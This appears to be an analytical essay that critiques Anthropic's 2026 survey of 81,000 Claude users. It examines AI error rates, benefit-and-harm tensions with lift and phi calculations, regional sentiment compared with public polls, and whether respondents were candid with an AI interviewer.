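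A hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so a high rate does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version at the start of November, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. The wrong answers made up roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answered fewer questions correctly, about 59%, but only about 5% wrongly.

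Error rates in everyday use are probably lower than on this test, because its questions are deliberately hard and test what a model has stored, while chatbots can often search the web. The test also doesn't measure some of what respondents complained about, such as whether a model will accept a correction. An employee in Brazil had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong.

Even if AI made fewer errors, it might not save people much checking, because a guess can look just like a correct answer. IEEE ComSoc quotes a military worker in Mexico who noticed AI's mistakes only in subjects they knew well and doubted they would spot them in others.

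## March 2026 results: hopes and fears in the same person

Many of the people who complained about AI's mistakes also relied on it to make decisions. Anthropic found five such tensions, in which the same ability of AI brings both a benefit and a harm, and calls the pattern "light and shade". For example, a lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them without it.

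These are the shares of respondents who discussed each side anywhere in the interview, and who had seen it firsthand:

| Benefit | Raised it | Had seen it | Harm | Raised it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
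| Time saved | 50% | 37% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

In every pair except the one about time, people who raised the benefit were more likely to have seen it than people who raised the harm. Anthropic thinks this is because people speak from experience about personal and immediate effects, and speculate about systemic or long-term ones such as job losses. Emotional dependence doesn't fit that explanation, because it is a personal harm and more than half of the people who raised it had not seen it.

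The interviewer's questions probably explain part of the gap. The interviewer asked people to recall AI helping them, but to predict how AI "could be developed" in ways they disliked. The interviews would therefore tend to record more firsthand benefits than firsthand harms, even if people had experienced both equally often.

### Learning and loss of skill

Students raised this tension more than any other group. More than half had experienced learning benefits, and 16% had noticed signs of cognitive atrophy. Only academics (19%) and teachers (24%) were more likely to have seen atrophy. Tradespeople had the second-highest rate of learning benefits, at 45%, but only 4% had seen atrophy. Self-employed researchers and people who were not working showed a similar pattern. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn, and less in schools and universities, where students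 are more likely to use it as a shortcut.

Teachers also see more learners than tradespeople do. If AI weakened the skills of one learner in 50, a teacher with 100 students could expect to see two cases, while a tradesperson who knew only their own progress would have a 2% chance of seeing one. A chatbot also can't do a plumber's main work for them. The difference between 24% and 4% is therefore weak evidence about how often AI harms each group's learning.

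Experiments are better evidence because researchers can take the AI away and test what people can do without it, but few such experiments exist. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to American schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. In those 20, students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they could use AI, but the results were mixed when they had to work without it. AI could also make learning feel easier while reducing deeper thinking. Tutoring tools that explained the reasoning step by step showed more promise than general chatbots. Much of the research involved adults, and some experiments lasted only 20 minutes.

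By November, Stanford's SCALE Initiative, which published that review in March, had 52 causal papers. They came from a collection of 1,686, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, where the March review had found none. The November update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford SCALE, 2026), still warns against generalising from these five to all American schools. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the effects can also depend on a child's age and the skill they are developing.

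Many of the more confident claims about AI in education rest on poor evidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each combined the results of many studies. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) also reports that large syntheses in this field are deeply flawed.

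The experiments support part of Anthropic's suggestion, since people who choose to learn something have more reason to ask for an explanation than for a finished answer. But they give reason to doubt some of the 30% who said they had seen learning benefits. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, students' gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to AI. Someone who always works with AI may not be able to tell whether they have learned something or are just producing better work. An entrepreneur in Germany thought they had probably learned more in half a year than a university degree could have taught them, which may be true, but nobody tested it.

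### Better decisions and unreliability

This is the only tension in which more people raised the harm than the benefit. Most people who raised either one had seen it themselves. A parent in Brazil whose son had received several confusing diagnoses said AI had helped them work out that he had a different condition, at a severe stage. A researcher in the United States was misled by what they called "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident answers that were consistent with one another but subtly wrong.

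People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised this tension at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliable AI firsthand, but lawyers were also the most likely to report better decisions. These results do not mean that AI makes more mistakes in law than elsewhere. People who consult AI about more decisions will see more good and bad advice, and lawyers have strong professional reasons to check a citation before relying on it. People in other jobs may receive just as many wrong answers without noticing.

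### Emotional support and dependence

Fewer people raised this tension than any other, but its benefit and harm were the most strongly linked. An office worker in Argentina used AI at 3am, when their wife was asleep and their psychologist was unavailable, to get through the wait for their medication to work, but said it did not replace human contact. A graduate student in the United States had begun to tell Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like an emotional affair. Someone in South Korea talked to Claude instead of a friend after the friendship became strained, and lost the friend.

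People who were not working were twice as likely as average to raise this tension and to describe some experience of dependence. They may have more time to talk to AI, fewer people to talk to, or both. Healthcare workers also stood out for both emotional support and dependence. They mentioned using Claude for emotional support at twice the rate of other professionals, but some of the dependence they described could have been in patients, because firsthand experience includes things people saw happen to others.

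*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) also found that people who used OpenAI's ChatGPT very heavily reported more signs of emotional dependence, both in an analysis of ChatGPT use and in a randomised trial. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The link between heavy use and dependence is a correlation, so heavy use may make people dependent, dependent people may use ChatGPT more, or loneliness may lead to both. The 81,000 interviews can't separate these possibilities either, because Anthropic spoke to each person only once. It later began a follow-up study that measures wellbeing over time.

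### Time saved and illusory productivity

Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, which made it the most common benefit. An engineer in Japan could go home earlier and have time for their family. But a freelance software engineer in France said their ratio of work to rest had not changed, because they had to run "faster and faster to stay in place".

The "illusory productivity" category combines two different problems. In one, a person spends as long checking AI's work as they would have spent doing it, so AI saves no time. In the other, AI does save time, but a client responds to the faster work by asking for more of it and gets the benefit. "Illusory" describes only the first problem well. Better models could solve that problem, but they might make the second one worse.

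Almost everyone who raised illusory productivity had seen it firsthand, and only 1% of respondents merely anticipated it. People under the illusion don't know it, so someone who thinks AI saves them an hour but loses that hour to corrections would appear in the table under time saved. Yu and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated how much time AI would save on short tasks, so the 17% who had noticed the problem may be only some of those affected.

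Self-employed people were the most likely to mention both time saved and time lost. Anthropic suggests they have no institution to protect them from a faster pace. They may also notice both more easily, because they set their own prices and hours and see directly whether faster work brings more money or just more work.

### Economic gain and displacement

Respondents speculated more about economic effects than about any other tension. A healthcare worker in the United States with no back-end software experience had launched an app with Claude's help. An American writer had lost a job to AI. Few respondents (4%) gave firsthand accounts of displacement, while 14% only anticipated it.

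Among entrepreneurs, small business owners and other independent workers, 47% had seen real economic gains, compared with 14% of people employed by institutions. The share was highest among employees with side projects, at 58%. Worry about displacement was fairly even across occupations. Anthropic calls freelancers the "exposed middle" and says that benefits and harms nearly cancel out for freelance creatives, since 23% had seen a benefit and 17% had seen their livelihood become precarious. But these percentages don't measure how much each person gained or lost, so they can't show that the effects nearly cancel out. The 17% is also about four times the average rate of firsthand displacement.

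The same occupations led when Anthropic counted everyone who was excited about economic benefits, whether or not they had seen any. Anthropic took this as a sign that their optimism was well calibrated, but about two-thirds of those people had already seen a benefit, so the two rankings were bound to look alike. Anthropic could have compared the benefits some people had seen with the hopes of people who had not yet seen any, though only later interviews could show whether those hopes came true.

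"Economic empowerment" also leaves out people who work faster in an ordinary job. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that respondents who reported the largest speed-ups were more worried about displacement, which is the same kind of tension, with faster work as the benefit.

### How to measure whether the two sides go together

Anthropic reports that someone who values emotional support from AI is "three times more likely" to also fear becoming dependent on it. This figure is a lift, meaning that the two themes occur in the same interview three times as often as they would if they were unrelated.

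The published shares are enough to reproduce it approximately. In the interviews, 16% raised support and 12% raised dependence, which would add up to 28% if nobody had raised both. But only 22% raised either, so 6% must have raised both. If support and dependence were unrelated, 16% × 12% = 1.9% would have raised both. The lift is 6 / 1.92, or about 3.1, close to the 3.0 that Anthropic calculated from exact figures. In a group of 1,000 respondents, the numbers would look like this:

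| | Raised dependence | Did not raise dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised support | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Did not raise support | 60 | 780 | 840 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 160 people who raised support, 60 (37.5%) also raised dependence. The "three times more likely" figure compares them with the 12% average for all respondents, which includes them. Among the 840 people who did not mention support, 7% raised dependence, so those who valued support were about five times more likely to raise it.

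The table also shows that 100 of the 160 people who valued emotional support did not mention dependence. FLARE Collective, which sympathises with people who have AI companions, argued from the lift that those who value emotional support are "the most aware" of its risks. They do mention dependence far more often than average, but most did not mention it, and the graduate student's account suggests that being aware of a risk doesn't mean a person can avoid it.

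Phi measures the same link on a scale from -1 to +1. With shares written as decimals, the formula is:

phi = (both − benefit × harm) / √(benefit × (1 − benefit) × harm × (1 − harm))

For emotional support and dependence, the numerator of phi is 0.06 − 0.0192 = 0.0408 and the denominator is 0.119, so phi is about 0.34. Phi would have been negative if the people who valued support and the people who feared dependence had been separate groups.

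For economic gain and displacement, Anthropic gives a phi of 0.16, the lowest of the five tensions, which average 0.25. By chance, 5% of respondents (28% × 18%) would have raised both sides. A phi of 0.16 implies that nearly 8% did, or 1.5 to 1.6 times as many. People who raised economic gains were therefore more likely than others to raise displacement, although Anthropic wrote that in this tension "the groups diverge".

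### Is the link stronger in firsthand accounts?

*What do you want from AI?* cites further figures from Anthropic's appendix. The average phi across the tensions was 0.20 in firsthand accounts and 0.07 in anticipated ones. For emotional support and dependence, the lift in firsthand accounts was 4.69. The essay concludes that people do not predict the drawbacks of a helpful tool but learn about them by using it.

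The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Both averages are lower than the overall 0.25, probably because many people had seen the benefit but only expected the harm. The Israeli lawyer, for example, had already saved time but was still wondering about losing a skill. Someone like that would count towards the overall link, but not towards a figure that requires the benefit and the harm to be both firsthand or both anticipated. The lawyer's fear is also the kind of prediction that the essay says people don't make.

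The numbers for emotional support suggest that such cases are common. Of all respondents, 13% had seen support and 5% had seen dependence, so a lift of 4.69 means that about 3% had seen both. That is half of the 6% who mentioned both, and the other half were anticipating at least one of them.

The rise in lift from 3.0 to 4.69 also makes the firsthand link look stronger than it is. Lift can reach higher values when themes are rarer, and firsthand accounts are rarer than all accounts. Phi for the firsthand accounts comes to about 0.33, almost the same as for all accounts. Because the interviews took place only once, they can't show whether people had expected the harm before they experienced it.

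### Do talkative people create the link?

Some people say more than others in interviews, and those who mention more benefits and more harms are more likely to mention both sides of a pair. This can produce a positive lift between unrelated themes.

Suppose half of the respondents are talkative and raise every theme at 1.5 times the average rate, while the other half raise every theme at 0.5 times. Within each half, mentioning a benefit is unrelated to mentioning a harm. The talkative half will raise both sides of a pair at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the rate expected by chance, and the quiet half at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times. These average to 1.25, so the lift is 1.25 even though there is no real link between the two sides.

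Anthropic found lifts of 1.6 to 3.0, so talkativeness of this size would explain a good part of the weakest link but little of the strongest. The talkative half would have to raise each theme about eight times as often as the quiet half to produce a lift of even 1.6. With two equal halves, the lift can't go above 2, even if the quiet half raises nothing.

The share of respondents who raised no concerns gives a rough check on how much talkativeness varied. The published shares imply that, if people's concerns were unrelated, about 10% would have raised none had everyone been equally talkative, and about 31% had half been eight times as talkative as the rest. The actual figure was about 11%. Anthropic filtered out people who did not answer the question about concerns, which removed some of the quietest, but the remaining respondents do not seem to have differed enough for talkativeness to explain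 most of the link.

Anthropic could test more directly whether talkativeness explains the link by measuring the lift for mismatched pairs, such as emotional support and economic displacement. If talkativeness were the explanation, the lift for those pairs would be nearly as high as for the matching ones. Anthropic already has the labels it needs, but its main report doesn't include this comparison.

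### Did the order of the questions create it?

The interviewer asked about fears after wishes, so someone who had just asked for emotional support might think of the related risk of dependence, which they would not have mentioned in a different conversation. The opening message in *Interview with Claude* also announced questions about hopes and concerns, so people could have both in mind from the beginning.

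Anthropic argues that the order of the interview can't fully explain the link, because if it did, the lift would be roughly the same for all five tensions and all groups of people. Instead, the lift ranges from 1.6 to 3.0.

But the same influence on every conversation would not produce the same lift for every pair. Suppose that benefits and harms are completely unrelated, and that the question about fears then persuades some of the people who raised a benefit to add the matching harm. If it persuades one in five of those who would not otherwise have mentioned it, and the final shares match Anthropic's, these are the lifts:

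| Tension | Lift from question order alone |
|---|---|
| Emotional support and dependence | 2.3 |
| Learning and cognitive atrophy | 1.7 |
| Economic gain and displacement | 1.7 |
| Time saved and illusory productivity | 1.5 |
| Better decisions and unreliability | 1.3 |

The lifts differ because some harms are more common than others. Dependence is rare, so a few extra mentions increase its rate a lot, while unreliability comes up so often that the same number barely changes its rate. In this invented example, emotional support again has the highest lift, even though only the order of the questions connects it to dependence. A range of lifts is therefore weak evidence against the objection.

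Anthropic's figures for phi are better evidence. In the example, phi is about 0.20 for both the emotional and the economic tension. In the real interviews, it was roughly twice as high for the emotional tension as for the economic one, so an equal push on every topic can't be the whole explanation. But the push may not have been equal, because someone who wishes for emotional support has already named what they might come to depend on, while someone who wishes to start a business hasn't mentioned losing a job.

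Anthropic also points out that people could have answered the question about fears by naming something that would keep their wish from coming true. For example, those who were excited about emotional support could have feared that developers would restrict it. Instead, they were more concerned about what would happen if they got what they wanted. This is good evidence that their worry about dependence was sincere, even if the question reminded them of it.

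The question about fears did not produce the tension for the developer who published *anthropic research subject #80,508*, who brought up both the comfort and the harm of confiding in a chatbot only in answer to the last question. They later wrote that "light and shade" more or less described how they felt. To measure how common such cases are, Anthropic would have to ask a random half of respondents about their fears first. If the lifts were the same in both halves, it could dismiss the objection.

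### Are there optimists and pessimists?

Anthropic concludes that people manage hope and fear at once rather than dividing into camps of AI optimists and pessimists. This is broadly true of most respondents. About 81% reported a step towards their vision and about 89% voiced a concern, so if both figures describe everyone in the study, at least 70% did both. But the interviewer asked everyone for a success and a fear, and even a firm optimist can think of something that might go wrong.

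Fewer people see a benefit and a harm in the same ability of AI than have both hopes and fears about AI in general. Only 6% of respondents raised both emotional support and dependence, and about 8% raised both economic gain and displacement. The shares for the other tensions are probably higher, because their themes are more common, but no more than 22% can have raised both sides of any tension. A person's hope and fear might also be about entirely different things, such as when a parent wants AI to cure a disease and dislikes deepfakes.

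Respondents still leaned one way or the other, even when they had mixed feelings about AI. Claude rated 67% of transcripts as positive about AI overall.

Selection bias matters here too. People who have seen only harm from AI seldom keep using Claude, so the interviews could show benefits and harms occurring together even if many people outside the study had seen only harm.

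## March 2026 results: differences between countries and languages

Respondents in poorer regions tended to be more positive about AI than those in richer ones, and were more likely to have no concerns about it. But most of the interviews came from richer regions. About 23,000 respondents lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half of the total. Sub-Saharan Africa has more than a billion people, but only about 2,000 took part. Anthropic rounds the number for Central Asia to zero thousand, which means fewer than 500 people there responded.

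The imbalance has little effect on the worldwide sentiment figure, because the regions did not differ much. Giving all twelve regions equal weight would raise the share of positive transcripts only from 67% to 69%. The imbalance matters more for claims about particular places, where the results for a whole region may come from a few hundred volunteers.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so hardly anyone there can have taken part. "East Asia" in its results therefore means mainly Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, although more than four-fifths of the region's people live in China. Including China might have made the region look much more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's annual AI Index, lists China among the most optimistic countries, while Stanford HAI's country comparison puts Japan among the least optimistic.

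### How positive each region was

Anthropic first wrote that 67% of people worldwide view AI positively, but corrected this to 67% of interviewees the day after publication. It also mapped the share of positive transcripts by country, and no country on the map fell below 60%. The map presumably leaves out the countries with the fewest respondents. Respondents came from 159 countries, so some countries must have had only a handful, and a few of those would probably have fallen below 60% by chance.

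Sim reports in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* that 63% of the 3,219 British respondents were positive about AI, compared with 64% in Germany and 65% in both France and Ireland. According to the website AI Scroll, Anthropic's figures were 66% for the United States, 70% for India and 71% for Brazil.

A separate chart compares regions by the share of transcripts with "negative" sentiment and the share that raised jobs and the economy as a concern:

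| Region | Respondents | "Negative" sentiment | Raised jobs and economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Central Asia | Under 500 | 31.1% | 15.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
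| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The country figures suggest that the "negative" rates include every transcript Claude did not rate as positive, even neutral ones. The United States must have supplied most of North America's respondents, and its 66% positive rate and the region's 34.5% negative rate add up to about 100%. So do India's 70% positive rate and South Asia's 30.8% negative rate. A summary for executives by Brandon Sneider lists Anthropic's positive rates as 75.8% for Sub-Saharan Africa and 64.4% for Western Europe. These are exactly 100% minus the negative rates in the table, though Sneider may have calculated them by subtracting.

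The figures would also add up if Claude had almost never given a neutral 4, but that is unlikely. In an Anthropic test, an earlier sentiment classifier labelled 11.6% of film reviews neutral, even though none were. Anthropic counted these neutral results as positive, the opposite of what it seems to have done here.

Counting neutral transcripts as negative can make a region look far more hostile to AI than it is. Western Europe's 35.6% could be 10% neutral and 25.6% negative, or 25% neutral and 10.6% negative. Neutral answers can be very common. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a recent Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 37% chose the middle answer. By Anthropic's apparent method, 89% of those respondents would count as negative. "Not rated positive" is a more accurate label for the column.

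### What people wanted in each region

Entrepreneurship appealed most in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Anthropic describes AI there as a way for people who lack capital to start a business without first finding investors, staff or infrastructure. An entrepreneur in Uganda said that getting funding from Africa was very difficult, so building technology that worked was probably the only way to establish themselves in the market. Another, in Cameroon, said they could not risk many failures, and that AI had taken 30 seconds to find a payment platform available in their region, a search that would otherwise have taken them a month.

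Learning was the main wish for 14% of respondents in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Many of them saw education as a way out of poverty. The figure for Central Asia is uncertain because even a random sample of 500 people would have a margin of error of three percentage points.

Respondents in North America and Oceania were the most likely to want AI to help them manage their lives. One respondent described the problem as "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty". An American healthcare professional, for example, had to make decisions at work that deeply affected other people's lives while caring for dying parents.

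Anthropic sums up the pattern as wealthier regions wanting AI to manage the complexity of life and developing regions wanting it to create opportunity. East Asia does not fit this pattern, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are wealthy, but 15% of East Asian respondents most wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region and above the 9.7% worldwide. East Asia also had the highest share for personal transformation, at 19%. From reading quotations, Anthropic's researchers noticed that people there often connected money with duty to their families, though Anthropic did not publish a count. One Korean user, for example, wanted to pay for their parents' retirement.

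Some of these differences could arise because the financial independence and entrepreneurship categories overlap. If a Korean and a Ugandan both want a business to support their parents, Claude might classify the one who talked mostly about family finances under financial independence and the one who talked mostly about the product under entrepreneurship.

Differences in users' jobs could also explain some of the differences between regions. If entrepreneurs make up a larger share of Claude users in Africa than in North America, a larger share of African respondents will want help with a business, even if entrepreneurs in both regions want the same things. Anthropic's main report does not compare people in the same occupation across regions.

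### What people worried about in each region

Unreliability, jobs and autonomy led the list of concerns in virtually every region. The clearest differences were further down:

| Concern | Worldwide | Western regions that stood out | East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 14.7% | North America 18%, Oceania 19% | 12% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Western Europe 17% | 7% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | | 18% |
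| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | | 13% |

Anthropic concluded that the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about what using it does to people. The figures support the first claim better than the second. East Asian respondents stood out mainly for raising surveillance less, about half as often as respondents worldwide. They raised cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning only one or two percentage points more often.

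Respondents in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia tended to raise fewer concerns of most kinds, especially abstract ones such as governance and misinformation. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, as did 17% in Central and South Asia, compared with 8% in North America and Oceania, and 9% in Western Europe.

Among people with at least one concern, about 27% in North America mentioned jobs, compared with 26% in South Asia, 25% in Western Europe and 22% in Sub-Saharan Africa. South Asians with at least one concern were therefore slightly more likely than their Western European counterparts to worry about jobs, although the regional table suggests the reverse.

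### Can Claude compare opinions in 70 languages?

Anthropic's main report gives the number of languages but no results by language. Readers can't tell how many interviews took place in each language, whether Claude rated interviews in some languages as more positive, or how often it misread them. The four published transcripts are all in English.

Two people with the same opinion may express it differently. Someone used to understatement might call a tool "quite useful" where an American would call it "amazing". If Claude rated the first comment a 4 and the second a 6, only the American would count as positive. Politeness could also push ratings up, because a respondent who considers it rude to criticise a host might speak more kindly about AI to an AI company's interviewer.

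The regions are so close together that a small bias could change their order. East Asia and North America were both 65.5% positive. If understatement led Claude to score five in every 100 East Asian transcripts below 5 when they deserved a 5, the region's true share would be 70.5%, ahead of South Asia.

Claude may also be less accurate in some languages. Anthropic tested its earlier sentiment classifier on English film reviews and tweets, so those tests don't show how well Claude judges tone in Korean or Amharic.

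Language probably doesn't explain the whole regional pattern, because regions that share a language still differed. Many respondents in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya probably gave their interviews in English, but 75.8% of transcripts from Sub-Saharan Africa were positive, compared with 63% from Britain. People speak Spanish and Portuguese in both Latin America and Southern Europe, but the share of positive transcripts was about eight percentage points higher in Latin America than in Southern and Eastern Europe. These comparisons are rough, since the European region includes many other languages and people use English differently in Lagos and London.

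Anthropic could make better comparisons with the interviews it already has. It could compare Spanish transcripts from Mexico and Spain, which would hold the language constant. It could also translate the same transcript into several languages and have Claude rate each version. If the ratings differed, the cause would be how Claude reads each language, since the opinion would be the same.

### How the results compare with polls

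Representative polls also find more optimism about AI in many poorer countries than in the West. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the first results of a survey by Microsoft and the polling company Gallup, which covers 37 countries so far and will eventually cover 140. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives.

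Gallup calls another pattern in the survey the "Paradox of the Worried West". People who use AI more tend to trust it more and worry less, but several wealthy countries with many daily users are among the most worried. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, named the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta in an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Western Europe, Oceania and North America also had some of the lowest shares of positive transcripts in Anthropic's study.

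But Claude users can be positive about AI in places where the public is not. Gallup found that more people felt negative than positive only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Among Claude users, about 66% were positive in the United States, 69% in North Africa and 71% in the Middle East. Anthropic's finding that no country fell below 60% therefore describes Claude users, not national opinion.

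Selection may also hide differences between Western countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds more negative views in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States than in the other five countries it covers. Another poll, described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. Among Claude users, the share who were positive was between 63% and 66% in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and France. People who dislike AI may not use Claude, which would shrink the gap between countries with many such people and countries with few.

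The results for East Asia show how much the treatment of mixed feelings matters. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in a Pew survey of 25 countries. East Asian Claude users, however, were no more positive than North American ones. Both results could be right, because Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited. A median of 42% did, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. If many people in a country had mixed feelings, Pew's figures for concern would be low, but the country's views would appear negative in Anthropic's chart.

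Such mixed feelings are common. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, many participants refused to choose. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, based on 32 countries, also found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal, and that the same people often felt both.

A person's country is a poor guide to what they think about AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a long-running collaboration between research institutes. The survey asked about AI taking over jobs, riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot. Only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers was between countries, and the rest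 was between people in the same country.

That small share is compatible with large gaps between national averages. Bautista and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which for yes-or-no answers is commonly calculated as:

share due to country = V / (V + π²/3)

V is the variance between countries, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a yes), and π²/3, about 3.29, stands for the variation between people within a country. If the share is 6% and the average country has 60% of adults worried about jobs, V is 0.21, and about two-thirds of countries should fall between 49% and 70%. The actual figures ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. A Filipino is much more likely to be worried than a Finn, but both countries have many people who are worried and many who are not.

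Applying the formula to Anthropic's regional figures gives less than 1%, so a respondent's region is a very weak predictor of whether Claude rated them as positive. Individual countries would probably account for somewhat more, because countries within a region also differ.

The ISSP is a limited comparison because its fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026. Some people answered before they had heard of ChatGPT and others after years of using it, so some of the apparent differences between countries could be due to timing.

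### Why people in poorer countries were more positive

Anthropic suggests that its users in poorer countries are more likely to be early adopters, who tend to be enthusiastic about new technology. Fewer people in those countries use AI. *Global AI adoption surges, but gaps emerge between nations, finds Microsoft* (Chambers) reports that AI uptake is nearly twice as high in the northern hemisphere as in the southern.

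But early adoption can't be the whole explanation, because polls of the public find a similar pattern. In a survey described by GZERO Media (2026), people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most likely to think AI would make society better on balance, and people in the United States and Canada were the least likely. Interviewing only Claude users may have narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries in Anthropic's study. American Claude users were far more positive than the American public, whereas in countries where most people like AI, users have less room to be more positive than the public.

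Anthropic also suggests that AI feels like less of a threat to jobs where it has not yet visibly entered people's work. This fits Anthropic's finding that people in more exposed occupations worried more about displacement. It also fits Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, in which people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The Philippines is a strong counterexample, since it had the most worry about jobs of any country in the ISSP but is much poorer than most of the others. Everyone Anthropic interviewed already used AI, so its absence from daily life explains the general public's views better than theirs.

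Worry about jobs also probably doesn't explain most of the difference in sentiment. Across the twelve regions, the two columns of percentages in the regional table are fairly closely correlated (about 0.73). But North Americans raised jobs only 6.4 percentage points more often than people in Sub-Saharan Africa, while the gap in positive sentiment was 10.3 points. Even if this worry had turned every one of those extra people from positive to not positive, it would explain at most 6.4 of the 10.3 points. More plausibly, if people who worry about jobs are 15 points less likely to be positive than others, it explains only about one point.

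The remaining explanation is that people in emerging economies see new technology as an opportunity. The wishes for businesses and education in Africa and South Asia fit this well, and GZERO Media also links optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic growth. But using the wishes as evidence is partly circular, because a person who asks AI to help them escape poverty must already believe that it might. A stronger test would compare people with the same wish and occupation in different countries. If Ugandan entrepreneurs who want to build a business were still more positive than American ones, differences in who uses Claude and what they want from it would not fully explain the gap.

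Wealth doesn't predict every country's view. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, roughly half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, similar to the share in the United States, Italy and Australia. But Brazilians were among the most hopeful in GZERO Media's figures about society, and 71% of Brazilian Claude users were positive. The surveys asked different people different questions, and a Brazilian could expect AI to help the country grow while worrying about its spread through daily life.

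## March to November 2026: whether people answer an AI interviewer candidly

The study's results depend on people having told Claude what they really thought. Anthropic wrote that it "did not expect so many deep, open, and thoughtful responses". A soldier in Ukraine said their "AI friends" had pulled them back to life, and recalled moments when dead people lay nearby. A healthcare worker in the United States said they were living in a homeless shelter. A bereaved woman described her longing and guilt towards her mother, and said she had no friends or family to confide in.

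According to *What do you want from AI?*, the researchers credited this openness partly to the questions and partly to people risking less socially by being vulnerable when the listener is not a person. *The Census*, a blog post about the study, accepts that people may fear judgement less but suggests that they might also "perform for the AI" by giving the answers they think a Claude user should give. The reader of *What do you want from AI?* who had drawn personal answers from plain open questions in other products thought Anthropic was giving the conversation too much credit. The reader argued that people open up like this if they care about the product and believe their feedback will guide its future. By November, The Irish Times had taken up the question in its business pages with *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026).

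Moving answers don't show how common candour was. If only one respondent in 100 had disclosed something painful, Anthropic would still have had about 800 such stories, and its main report doesn't give the actual number. It's also unclear why people were candid. The interviewer was a machine, adapted its questions to the answers and came from the company that makes Claude, and these features could each have affected candour. An experiment has to change one feature and keep the others the same to separate their effects.

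### Talking to a machine instead of a person

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call *social desirability bias*. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites years of research suggesting that people are more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys than in interviews with another person. But a simple web form has no human listener either, so this research doesn't show that people are more candid with an AI interviewer than with a form.

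The same review cites a finding by Rhim and colleagues that people disclosed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots, but with slightly more social desirability bias. Anthropic's interviewer was very conversational and often praised and thanked respondents. If the finding applies to it, respondents may have told it more private things than they would have written on a form, but also presented themselves a little more favourably.

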